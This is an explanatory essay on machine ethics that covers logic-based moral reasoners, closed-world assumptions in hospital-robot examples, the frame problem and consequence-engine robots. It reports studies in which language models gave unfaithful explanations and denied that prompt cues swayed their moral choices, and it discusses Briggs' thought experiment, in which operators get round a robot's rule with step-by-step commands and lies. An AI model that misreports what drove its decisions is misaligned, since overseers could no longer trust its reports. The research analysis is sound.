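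To answer "What would have changed the verdict?", the program can change one fact at a time and rerun the reasoner. The prohibition disappears if the tablet is a vitamin, if Ms Lee would not believe the robot, or if she agreed earlier to have her medicine disguised. These answers are exact because the program computes them with the same rules that produced the verdict. They can also reveal a bad rule. A nurse will probably want to change R2 after reading that the robot may lie to patients who won't believe it.

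Answering this question can take more work than answering "why". Suppose another rule forbids the robot to discuss medicines without a nurse's approval, and no nurse has approved. The action is now forbidden for two independent reasons, and changing the tablet to a vitamin would remove only one. To answer correctly, the program has to find every proof of the prohibition and a set of changes that invalidates them all.

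Permissions are harder to explain. The robot stays silent when it finds no rule against silence, so the only thing it can show is a failed search. A full explanation would have to say why each rule did not apply, so it would grow with the knowledge base. A successful model check is similarly hard to explain. A failed check can produce a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps an engineer can follow, but a report that the checker visited 54 states and found nothing wrong gives a reader little to examine.

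Proofs can also become too long to read. Each step is equally necessary to the proof, including steps no person would mention, such as the one from "sedative" to "not a vitamin". A program can leave out whatever the reader is likely to take for granted, but an error may be in one of the omitted steps. Systems that weigh arguments for and against an action can instead report the strongest considerations on each side.

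A system can give a clear explanation for a wrong act. Suppose a clerk enters another patient's consent form in Ms Lee's file. The robot then tells her that the sedative is a vitamin, and when her daughter complains, it explains that Ms Lee agreed to this in advance. The derivation is valid and the robot reports it accurately, but Ms Lee never agreed. Because the explanation includes the false premise, the daughter can challenge it if she knows it is false, or ask to see the form. But if she trusts the record, a clear explanation could make her less likely to object.

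### How people respond to moral explanations

An explanation protects people only if they check it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. The experiment compared advice on a moral dilemma with and without an argument, and attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The advice influenced participants' judgments whether or not it included an argument. Participants considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than the advisor, but this did not noticeably weaken the influence of its advice.

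The researchers suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing, so people welcome any advice that resolves them, then find reasons for following it. If this is right, adding a justification will not by itself make people more careful. However, the participants read ordinary arguments rather than formal derivations, which might affect people differently. The numbered facts in a derivation might encourage readers to check them against a patient's file, or the appearance of proof might discourage questions.

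### Whether language models' explanations reflect their verdicts

A theorem prover's proof consists of the steps that led to its verdict. Language models also explain their moral verdicts, usually in much clearer prose, but the explanation is further text that the model generates, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether it does. The researcher adds a single factor to the prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. The explanation is faithful if both happen or neither does.

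By a similar standard, models often leave out what influenced them. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asked models from five families which of two groups of people to save, then added a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one of the groups. On average, the cues changed how often models chose a group by 15 percentage points. Sometimes a cue in favour of a group made models choose that group less often.

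For a sample of choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its decision and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. GPT-5.2 did this in 83% of its backfire trials on the rescue task, while DeepSeek, which had far fewer such trials, admitted the influence in 92% of them.

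The 78% figure shows that the models' own reports are a poor guide to what affects their choices overall, but it doesn't mean that 78% of the denials were false. A backfire is a change in how often a model makes a choice over many trials. If a cue lowers the rate from 50% to 35%, the model would have made the same choice without the cue in most trials, so a denial in those trials could be correct.

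Reasoning that a model writes before it decides is more plausibly part of how it decides. *MoReBench* (2025) tested this by replacing the reasoning of three open-weight models with other text, including arguments contrary to the model's own, and found that the replacement could change the action the model chose. It also found a moderate correlation (r = 0.472) between the quality of the models' moral reasoning and the quality of their final answers. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that the written reasoning can affect the decision, though factors missing from the text may affect it too.

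*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) supports the same conclusion with experiments on models that judge an action to be wrong but choose it when given an incentive. When the models reasoned about what was at stake, in up to 512 tokens (word fragments), their choices moved back towards their own judgment. Restating the situation at the same length, without evaluating it, had a smaller effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered and not just the extra computation.

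*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that language models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and more consequentialist ones when they decided first. Yet the models that reasoned first were also more likely to save the larger group, which is the consequentialist choice. This mismatch makes it hard to treat either set of reasons as a plain account of the decision. The researchers suspect that models that decide first rely on patterns from training and construct a justification afterwards.

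Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model's verdict easier to sway. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine mostly older models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer, without saying why. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more likely to change their answers, whether the hint pointed towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. On moral questions, models abandoned a correct answer after a strong misleading hint 37.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one after a strong helpful hint 36.8% of the time. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models do not distinguish between helpful and misleading moral pressure. However, before receiving any hint, the models matched the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which had two options each, so they were doing no better than guessing and had little basis for telling a helpful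 hint from a misleading one.

Appeals to abstract principles also don't show that a model's explanation is faithful. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used other models to classify more than 600 responses from 13 language models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86% fell into the top two stages, which appeal to such principles, compared with roughly 20% of people. Reasons and choices were broadly consistent, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined high-stage reasons with choices more typical of lower stages. The study did not test what caused the choices, so even the consistent models may have been rationalising.

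Language models also do badly at identifying what would have changed their verdict. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which is not specifically about morality, asked models to alter an input so that their own decision would change. The models tended to propose changes much larger than necessary, and the small changes they proposed often failed to alter the decision. Telling the models to predict their own response first did not help much.

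A researcher can get a better answer by changing the prompt and running the model again, as Blandfort and colleagues did. The hospital robot's program varies its facts in the same way, but the method is less conclusive with a language model. The robot has a finite list of facts to vary, and the same facts always produce the same verdict. There are endless ways to change a prompt, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so the researcher needs many trials to learn the effect of a single sentence.

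## How complete knowledge is built into the reasoning

In its derivation about Ms Lee's sedative, the robot concluded that she had not agreed to have her medicine disguised because it had no record of her agreement. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this inference. Designers add it as a convention, which is sound only if the record is complete.

### The closed-world assumption

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave this convention a precise form. One of Reiter's examples is a database of four teachers and three students:

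| Teacher | Students in the database |
|---|---|
| a | A, B |
| b | B |
| c | C |
| d | None |

Most people who were asked which teachers do not teach B would answer c and d. In ordinary logic, however, the database does not imply this, because a missing entry proves nothing. Somebody would have to add "c does not teach B", "d does not teach B" and six more negative statements to cover all 12 pairs. In a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, so writing them all down may not be feasible. The closed-world assumption supplies them automatically:

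```
CWA(KB) = KB ∪ { ¬A : A is an atomic statement and KB ⊬ A }
```

An atomic statement is a simple statement about named individuals, such as "c teaches B". If the knowledge base (KB) does not imply an atomic statement, the reasoner adds the statement's negation.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which the reasoner uses only what the knowledge base implies, so the answer to a question can be yes, no or unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, "unknown" is not a possible answer, because the reasoner can always derive either an atomic statement or its negation. As Reiter put it, leaving the negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school were unsure whether a teaches C, it could not use the convention. Reiter thought that assuming total knowledge was warranted in most applications, and gave databases of flights and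 spare parts as examples.

The closed-world assumption can produce contradictions when knowledge is partial. Suppose Ms Lee's file contains a note that she is allergic to penicillin or to codeine, but nobody remembers which. The note doesn't establish either allergy, so the assumption adds that she is allergic to neither drug, which contradicts the note. Reiter proved that a consistent knowledge base stays consistent under the assumption if it contains only Horn clauses, a simple form of statement that covers plain facts and ordinary if-then rules. But a Horn clause cannot express that one of two things is true without specifying which, so a designer who uses only Horn clauses has to leave the note out.

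### Negation as failure

Logic programs usually apply a similar convention by searching for proofs. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a rule that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. In the following program, which is about giving Ms Lee penicillin, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
prescribed.
harmful   :- allergic.
permitted :- prescribed, not harmful.
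```

To find out whether the drug is permitted, the program goes through these steps:

1. The only rule for "permitted" requires "prescribed" and "not harmful". The program finds "prescribed" among its facts.
2. To establish "not harmful", it starts a separate attempt to prove "harmful".
3. The only rule for "harmful" requires "allergic". No fact or rule supports "allergic", so the attempt fails.
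4. The program counts "not harmful" as true and derives "permitted".

Clark showed that the rule yields only negative conclusions that follow logically from a "completed" knowledge base. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains how to build one. If the rules for a are a :- b₁ and so on up to a :- bₙ, the completion replaces them with a ↔ (b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ), so that a is true if and only if one of its listed conditions is. A statement that no fact or rule supports becomes false. For the penicillin program, the completion is:

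```
prescribed ↔ true
allergic   ↔ false
harmful    ↔ allergic
permitted  ↔ prescribed ∧ ¬harmful
```

The second and third lines rest on the assumption of complete knowledge. There the program treats a blank in the file as meaning that Ms Lee has no allergy, and it treats allergy as the only way penicillin could harm her. Its verdict depends on both claims, even though the designer may not believe either of them.

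Negation as failure does not always agree with the closed-world assumption. Suppose a designer adds one rule that infers an allergy to amoxicillin, a related drug, from an allergy to penicillin, and another that infers the reverse. If the file mentions neither allergy, a simple search for one leads to the other and back again without end. The completion implies only that Ms Lee has both allergies or neither, whereas the closed-world assumption implies that she has neither, because neither follows from the knowledge base.

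### The lists of people and actions

To conclude that an action harms nobody, a reasoner also needs to know everyone who could be harmed. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, identified two further assumptions behind ordinary databases: the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist (domain closure), and different names refer to different individuals (unique names).

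Suppose a rule permits the hospital robot to move a bed if doing so endangers nobody, and the knowledge base contains this statement of domain closure:

```
∀x ( x = lee ∨ x = brown ∨ x = nurse )
```

After checking three people, the reasoner can prove that nobody is in danger, and the proof is still valid if an unregistered visitor is standing behind the bed. The unique-names assumption can also fail without producing an error. If Ms Lee arrived in an emergency, the hospital may have opened a second file for her as "patient 14". The reasoner will treat patient 14 as a different person, and if her allergy is recorded only in that file, it will conclude that Ms Lee has no allergy.

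The trolley programs likewise depended on the modeller's list of actions, so a verdict that no better action was available meant only that there was none on the list.

A designer who knows about a particular gap can mark it without giving up the closed world elsewhere. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, did this by giving an unknown individual a new name and omitting the statements that would distinguish it from other individuals. Suppose Ms Lee's file records an allergy to some unidentified drug, u. Nothing implies that u is different from penicillin, so the reasoner can't prove that she is not allergic to penicillin. It can still prove that Mr Brown, whose only recorded allergy is to codeine, is not allergic to penicillin. In Reiter's scheme, an empty answer to a yes-or-no question means "I don't know", not "no". The method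 works only for gaps that somebody knows about, because somebody has to enter u.

### One program in three versions

Suppose a doctor has prescribed penicillin for Ms Lee, and her file does not record whether she is allergic to it. What the robot may do depends on how the designer treats the missing information.

Answer set programming makes the choice explicit by using two kinds of negation, "not p" when p cannot be proved and "-p" when p is established as false. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added the second, stronger kind because traditional logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. Lierler (2024) explains in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* that, with both kinds, a program with a single answer set can answer "yes" if the set contains p, "no" if it contains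 -p, and "unknown" if it contains neither.

All three versions of the penicillin program begin with the same lines:

```
prescribed.
harmful  :- allergic.
-harmful :- -allergic.
```

The permissive version allows the drug unless the program can prove harm:

```
permitted :- prescribed, not harmful.
forbidden :- not permitted.
```

The strict version allows it only if the program can prove that it is harmless:

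```
permitted :- prescribed, -harmful.
forbidden :- not permitted.
```

The reporting version has a separate verdict for cases where the program can prove neither:

```
permitted :- prescribed, -harmful.
forbidden :- harmful.
unknown   :- not harmful, not -harmful.
```

The table shows each version's verdict before and after a nurse fills in the missing fact:

| Version | Allergy not recorded | Nurse adds "allergic" | Nurse adds "-allergic" |
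|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Permitted | Forbidden; withdraws "permitted" | Permitted |
| Strict | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted; withdraws "forbidden" |
| Reporting | Unknown | Forbidden; withdraws "unknown" | Permitted; withdraws "unknown" |

The permissive and strict versions differ only in whether the rule for "permitted" contains "not harmful" or "-harmful". Given the same facts about Ms Lee, they reach opposite verdicts, so choosing between them is a moral decision about which mistake to risk. The permissive version could lead to a fatal allergic reaction, but the strict version isn't always safer, because it could leave a serious infection untreated.

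A designer can also cancel the caution of the other two versions by accident. Gelfond and Lifschitz, whom Lierler quotes, express the closed-world assumption for a single property as a rule. For allergies it would be:

```
-allergic :- not allergic.
```

With this line added, the strict and reporting versions both permit the drug when the file is blank. In a large knowledge base, the line could be far from the rules about permission. But writing the assumption as a rule lets the designer apply it to some properties and not others, for instance by treating the list of prescriptions as complete but not the list of allergies.

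The designer has to specify what the robot does when the answer is "unknown". *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (2019) gives an example in which a school awards scholarships using incomplete records. If the program can derive neither that a student is eligible nor that the student is ineligible, a rule requires an interview. Similarly, a rule could have the robot call a nurse when the answer is unknown.

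The test for "unknown" can fail when a program has several answer sets. The solver represents the note that Ms Lee is allergic to penicillin or codeine with two answer sets, one for each allergy. The reporting version forbids penicillin in the answer set with the penicillin allergy, but reports "unknown" in the one with the codeine allergy, which contains no information about penicillin. It therefore reports "unknown" in only one of the two answer sets, even though nobody knows whether penicillin would harm her.

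*A survey of advances in epistemic logic program solvers* (2018) describes the same fault in a scholarship example that Gelfond published in 1991. The remedy is an operator K, where "K p" means that p belongs to every answer set. The rule for Ms Lee becomes "unknown :- not K harmful, not K -harmful", and "unknown" then appears in both answer sets. Programmers can use such results in further rules. In *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021), for example, a student who needs an interview in every answer set also gets an appointment.

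Even with this repair, the reporting version detects only the gaps its designer thought of. Suppose the nurse records that Ms Lee has no allergy, but Ms Lee is taking another medicine that interacts dangerously with penicillin. The program has no term for interactions, and its rule "-harmful :- -allergic" treats the absence of an allergy as proof that the drug is harmless. It therefore reports "permitted" instead of "unknown".

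### Withdrawing a verdict

In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove any. In each of the three penicillin programs, the nurse's entry can remove a verdict, so the programs are non-monotonic.

Dyoub and colleagues recommend answer set programming for machine ethics partly because its non-monotonic reasoning can handle rules with exceptions. For example, a designer can write a rule that a robot gives patients their prescribed drugs unless something is abnormal, then add kinds of abnormality later without changing the rule.

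*Complete Knowledge Assumption* shows that a program's conclusions can change repeatedly as a user adds facts. If the program has no information about a holiday resort, it concludes that the resort is away from the beach. If the user adds that the resort is on a beach, the program withdraws this conclusion and infers that guests can swim there. If the user then adds that the beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city, the program withdraws the inference about swimming. It restores that inference if the user also adds that the resort is in British Columbia.

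The program never indicates that a further fact could reverse its answer. Neither does the permissive penicillin program, which returns "permitted" both when the allergy field is blank and when a nurse has recorded that Ms Lee has no allergy. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell these cases apart, and the program doesn't start a search for the missing entry. It revises its verdict only after somebody supplies the fact, and by then Ms Lee may already have swallowed the tablet.

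Dyoub and colleagues say that "not A" in a rule means A "can be safely assumed to be false". But the solver treats A as false whenever the program gives no support for it. Whether this is safe depends on how the facts were collected, which the solver does not check.

### The care robot and the full state of the world

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, state the assumption of complete knowledge most clearly. They describe the state of the world as a list of variables, ω = ⟨ω₁, …, ωₙ⟩, which could include the time of day, the robot's position and what each patient needs. At any moment the machine knows only some of these values, say the first k, which make up its partial state θ = ⟨ω₁, …, ωₖ⟩. If Ω is the set of all possible worlds, the worlds that fit what the machine knows are:

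```
Ω_θ = { ω ∈ Ω : the first k values of ω are θ }
```

A statement is unknown if it is true in some of the worlds in Ω_θ and false in others.

Baum and colleagues define a moral principle as a function that takes a complete state of the world, ω, and returns the options that are permissible in that state. They regard this as the natural way to frame the problem, because moral and legal norms apply to the actual situation, whatever the machine knows about it. A "deontic filter" finds the highest-ranking principles that apply in ω and keeps only the options that all of them permit. A planner then chooses among those options.

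Baum and colleagues describe a battery-powered robot that looks after up to three hospital patients in separate rooms. A patient can send it a request for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation, but the robot does not learn what the request is for. They withhold this information because patients who could state a priority might be tempted to claim the highest one every time. The robot does know its position, its battery level and how likely each task is. It can either answer the request or recharge.

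Baum and colleagues use the same robot to explain why a filter is necessary. Suppose the robot is in a room with a patient who needs resuscitation, but helping would drain its battery, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. A planner that maximises expected utility might send the robot to recharge. Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would object, and that people would not trust a robot they had seen turn around and leave. The filter prevents this by requiring the robot to answer any high-priority request.

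Suppose a new request arrives when the robot has enough energy to serve it but not to get back to the charging station afterwards. The filter's output depends on the task:

| Priority of the hidden task | What the filter permits |
|---|---|
| High, such as resuscitation | Answering the request |
| Neither high nor low | Either option |
| Low, such as fetching water | Recharging |

The robot's partial state θ is the same in all three rows. A program that uses only θ must therefore give the same output in all three, so no such program can reproduce the filter. A faster or more powerful reasoner would not help, because the information is missing. Neither option is permissible in every row, so the robot has no safe choice.

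The three penicillin programs correspond to three ways of handling θ. A permissive robot may take any option that is permissible in at least one possible world, so it may answer or recharge. A strict robot may take only options that are permissible in all of them, so it can do neither and stands still. A reporting robot announces that the verdict is unknown. If the designer instead closes the world, with a rule that a request has low priority unless the program can prove otherwise, the robot recharges even if the patient's heart has stopped.

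Only the moral part of this design needs the whole of ω. The planner maximises expected utility, which it can calculate from θ and the probabilities of the unknown values.

Baum and colleagues conclude that with full knowledge of the world "the task of Machine Ethics becomes quite simple". The machine would evaluate the filter and pass the permitted options to the planner. But they consider such knowledge practically impossible. Even a complete description of the present might not be enough, because the verdict may depend on an action's actual effects, and working those out raises the frame problem. They accept that a machine with partial knowledge will sometimes act in morally suboptimal ways, and for uncertain cases they propose weighing the possible worlds by their probability.

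The word "simple" applies only to using principles that somebody has already chosen and ranked correctly. Baum and colleagues also set aside dilemmas in which equally ranked principles leave no permissible option. Full knowledge of the facts would not resolve these dilemmas.

One could object that principles don't have to be functions of ω. A hospital might instead forbid the robot to give a drug unless the file shows that somebody has asked the patient about allergies. The robot can apply this rule using θ alone, without assuming that a blank means "no". But following it doesn't guarantee that the drug is harmless, because the patient may have answered wrongly. The rule is a practical substitute for the principle against harming patients, and somebody has to judge whether it is close enough.

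### When a closed world is justified

Reiter's airline database is a good example of a complete register. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the flight does not go there. *The Closed World Assumption*, a section of a University of Texas course text, gives the example of a firm that removes a company from its list of approved suppliers if it has bought nothing from that company in the last 24 months. The firm can rely on its own order records. In both cases the organisation that keeps the records also controls the facts, since the airline decides where its planes fly and the firm places the orders.

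Some hospital records are complete by definition. If a drug can be prescribed only through the hospital's computer system, a drug without an entry there has not been prescribed. Similarly, if a fixed protocol lists the five tasks that a robot may perform without a nurse, the robot lacks permission for everything else. Allergy records are different because a patient can have an allergy that nobody has written down. A list of the ways the robot's permitted tasks could hurt someone cannot be complete by definition either, because a task can cause harm that nobody listed.

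Closed-world reasoning can also work for facts that the record-keeper does not control, as long as everyone who enters information follows the same convention. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives an example about household wiring in which users report only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken. The program infers that every other switch is down and every other breaker works. This saves users effort, but the inference is sound only if they leave a switch out because it is down and not because they haven't checked it.

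A ward could adopt this convention for allergies if nurses asked every patient on admission and entered every allergy they heard about. The convention would fail for a patient who arrived unconscious, so a careful designer would make the closed-world rule conditional:

```
-allergic :- asked_about_allergies, not allergic.
```

With this rule, the reporting version of the program answers "unknown" until a nurse records having asked Ms Lee. If the nurse has asked and the file still lists no allergy, the program permits the penicillin, even if Ms Lee has an allergy that she doesn't know about.

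## When facts are missing, false or too many to process

Asking every patient about allergies closes only a gap that the designer foresaw. A robot can also receive false information, or have all the facts it needs and fail to work out in time what follows from them. Briggs (2012) argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that better moral reasoning would not solve these problems. Even if a robot had a perfect moral reasoner, other software would still have to turn camera images and stored knowledge into the statements that the reasoner takes as input, such as "this soldier is surrendering". If that software makes a mistake, the reasoner may approve a wrongful killing.

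Briggs observed that machine ethicists had so far assumed such statements were available, and had not tackled the problem of getting them right. To get them right, a robot would need to solve the frame problem in moral situations and infer what the people around it believe and intend.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, while using logic to represent the effects of actions. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. An axiom that states what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same, so with n actions and m changeable properties, a designer might need up to n × m extra statements. A hospital robot with 20 actions and 500 properties could need 10,000, most of them as obvious as "fetching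 water does not change Ms Lee's allergies".

Logicians have since found more compact solutions. In one that Reiter published in 1991, each property has a single axiom that lists everything that can change it. For a tower of cans it might be:

```
standing after action a  ↔  a rebuilds the tower, or
                            (standing before a, and a does not topple it)
```

The hospital robot would then need 500 axioms instead of 10,000 statements. The event calculus, which the trolley programs use, also assumes that a property persists until an event ends it. Both methods depend on a form of closed-world reasoning, in which the reasoner treats the listed causes as the only ones. If the designer forgets one way the tower can be toppled, and it falls that way, the reasoner can still prove that it is standing.

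In a 1984 essay, *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term more broadly for the difficulty of considering only what matters. In Dennett's story, a robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has the information that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb.

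The designers then build R1D1, which works out the implications of its actions before it acts. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Its successor, R2D1, is supposed to ignore irrelevant implications, but the bomb explodes while it is still marking thousands of them to be ignored.

All three robots have the facts about the room, but R1 considers too few implications and the other two consider too many. R2D1 has to examine each implication before it can dismiss it. A short list of axioms doesn't solve this problem, because it still has endless consequences.

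In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) extended the frame problem, which they also call the relevance problem, to ethics. Many cognitive scientists describe thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules like those in a computer program. Horgan and Timmons argued that the frame problem helps us understand what morality is like and how people master it. They thought it supports the view that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality, and that people can be morally competent without them.

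The case of Ms Lee shows why moral relevance is hard to specify in advance. The colour of a tablet normally has no moral importance, but if she recognises her sedative because it is blue, giving her a white version without telling her could deceive her. A designer is unlikely to list colour as a morally relevant feature, and a robot that considered every feature of every object would end up like R1D1. The principle against deception may still hold without exception, even though no finite list covers all the ways to deceive someone.

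### One rule about soda-can towers

Briggs devised a thought experiment so simple that any failure could not be due to the moral reasoning. A robot called M1 is in a room with several towers of soda cans, each a different colour, and knows who owns each tower. Its only moral rule is not to knock down any tower that its operator does not own. The operator owns all the towers except the red one, whose owner is absent.

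When the operator tells M1 to knock down the red tower, it refuses, but it also accepts simple movement commands. The operator steers it until it faces the red tower and says "go straight", and M1 drives into the tower. It had no rule stating that driving into a tower knocks it down. An axiom like the one above would not have helped if driving were missing from its list of ways to topple the tower, because M1 could then have proved that going straight was harmless.

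A designer can easily add the missing rule, but other cases remain. The red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If M1 can also move, throw and repaint things, the operator can get around the rule in many more ways, such as by ordering M1 to paint the red tower green and then to knock down the green tower.

Restricting the domain helps. Without movement commands, the operator could not have used this trick, and in a room with three fixed towers a designer could probably list every way to knock one down. But it also makes the robot less useful. If the designer instead adds every rule that could matter, the robot may spend too long checking them. Briggs gives the example of a military robot that considers millions of ways its operators might be misusing it when it should be defending them from an attack.

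Briggs discusses two mechanisms that Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots in 2009. One lets an operator override the robot's moral software after entering credentials, which the system saves for later review. This would end the paralysis, but the person overriding the software may be trying to misuse the robot. The other is a "guilt" counter that goes up whenever the robot learns or deduces that it has acted unethically, making the robot more cautious from then on. The counter can work even when no one has identified which rule or fact was wrong, but it doesn't protect against the first mistake.

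The next three robots in the thought experiment have the missing causal rule, so the operator tries lying to them:

- GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", believes everything the operator says. The operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green. GI-1 knocks the tower down.
- GI-2 can check its own sensors and trusts them over what people say, so this lie fails. The operator then says that the former owner has given the red tower away, and GI-2 knocks it down.
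- GI/PS-1 (the added letters stand for "paranoid skeptic") stops believing the operator after any unethical command. The lies no longer work, but neither does the robot when an honest user forgets which tower is which. The user gives a forbidden command by mistake and cannot explain, because GI/PS-1 no longer believes anything the user says.

The lie about ownership is harder to deal with than the lie about colour. A camera can show that a tower is red, but no sensor can detect that its owner gave it away. The operator's statement could also have been true, and then it would have been a mistake to refuse. A register of owners would help if somebody kept it up to date.

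Briggs says that to identify a malicious operator, the robot needs to know that the operator knows the rule, realises the command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. The robot could check by warning the operator that going straight would knock down the red tower. An honest operator would probably apologise and withdraw the command, but a dishonest one could lie again, so the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty from the operator's own answers. Briggs had no complete solution, but pointed to research by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on how a doctor might assess patients who may be lying to obtain painkillers. Bridewell and Isaac propose forming and testing hypotheses about the patient's state of mind, such as ill intent or ignorance.

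The robots in this thought experiment were never built, so it shows how a system can fail but not how often real systems do. Briggs regarded the failures as long-standing general problems of AI, not as proof that ethical robots are impossible. On this view, nothing in principle prevents a solution, although it may be a long way off.

### Robots that simulate before they act

Instead of listing the effects of every action, a designer can give a robot a simulator and let it compute them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tried this with small wheeled robots. Their design includes a "consequence engine", which runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats these steps:

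1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and any people nearby.
2. It simulates each action that the robot could take next, along with what the people would do.
3. It scores the danger to everyone, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. It passes the scores to a rule that limits which actions the controller may choose.

In their illustration, a robot and a person are both approaching a hole:

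| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under this rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ between actions, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, which leads to a minor collision but keeps the person out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule resembles Asimov's first law, but do not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense that an ethicist would accept.

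The experiment used an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for a person and headed straight for the hole, because it could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine restarted every half second, so each cycle allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to test about 30 possible moves for 10 seconds each.

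In the first trial, robot A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it had to save H, and it did so in every run. Once the simulation showed that H would fall in, A left its route and drove into H's path. This triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away from the hole. A then continued to its own goal.

The third trial added another robot, H2, which approached the hole at the same time and from the same distance as H. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, in 33 runs, A saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs, although it usually had time to do so in the others. Videos of the failures showed A setting off towards one robot, turning towards the other almost immediately, and reaching neither in time. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same position or at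 exactly the same moment. The simulation therefore sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A was already on its way when it detected danger to the other.

Missing facts did not cause these failures. A had the positions of the hole and both robots, and its predictions were good enough to save H every time in the second trial. But it made a new decision every half second, and nothing in its program made it stick to the previous one. Deciding so often also helped, because it corrected errors in the simulation, which assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line.

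Winfield and colleagues deliberately did not add a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on one. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one victim over another, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule to finish a rescue once it has begun. Such a rule would favour neither victim and would probably have saved at least one robot far more often.

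Simulation avoids M1's mistake. A physics simulator would show the red tower falling, and also a neighbouring tower falling on it, without a separate rule for each case. However, it can show only what its designers put into it, and a model of physics doesn't include who owns a tower. Winfield and colleagues programmed the arena into the simulator in advance, so A could not have responded to a second hole that appeared during the run.

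### Judging a whole plan

Robot A compared about 30 single moves. Comparing sequences of moves would have been a better way to save both H and H2, but there are 900 sequences of two moves and 27,000 of three. Even if each sequence of two took only 10 seconds of simulated time, the laptop would have needed 15 seconds to test all 900, but in one failed run A missed its chance about five seconds after it detected the danger.

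Lindner and colleagues ask how hard it is to judge whether a sequence of actions is morally permissible when the facts are complete. They assume that the program has the starting situation, the exact effects of every action, the timing of every outside event and the moral value of everything that could result. They judge the finished plan as a whole because a step that does some harm may be necessary for a much better result later.

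| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | No harm in the final state would disappear if the agent skipped some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets the five conditions, including the one on means | co-NP-complete |
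| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any of the harms in its final state | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square. Computer scientists usually call such problems tractable. The deontological check is especially quick because somebody has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral, so the program only has to look up each action in the plan once.

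The do-no-harm check is harder because several actions can cause the same harm. Suppose a robot's plan gives a patient two doses of a drug, either of which would injure them. If the program removes one dose from the plan, the injury still happens, so neither dose appears to make a difference. The program detects that the plan is harmful only when it removes both. In general, it may have to try every subset of the actions. A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, and a plan with 40 has about a trillion. Checking whether a harm is a means to the goal is similarly difficult, because the harm may occur at several points in the plan and the program may have to delete different combinations of them.

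If a problem is co-NP-complete, a "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For the two doses, the proof is the pair of actions to remove. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, however, no method finds such a proof quickly in every case.

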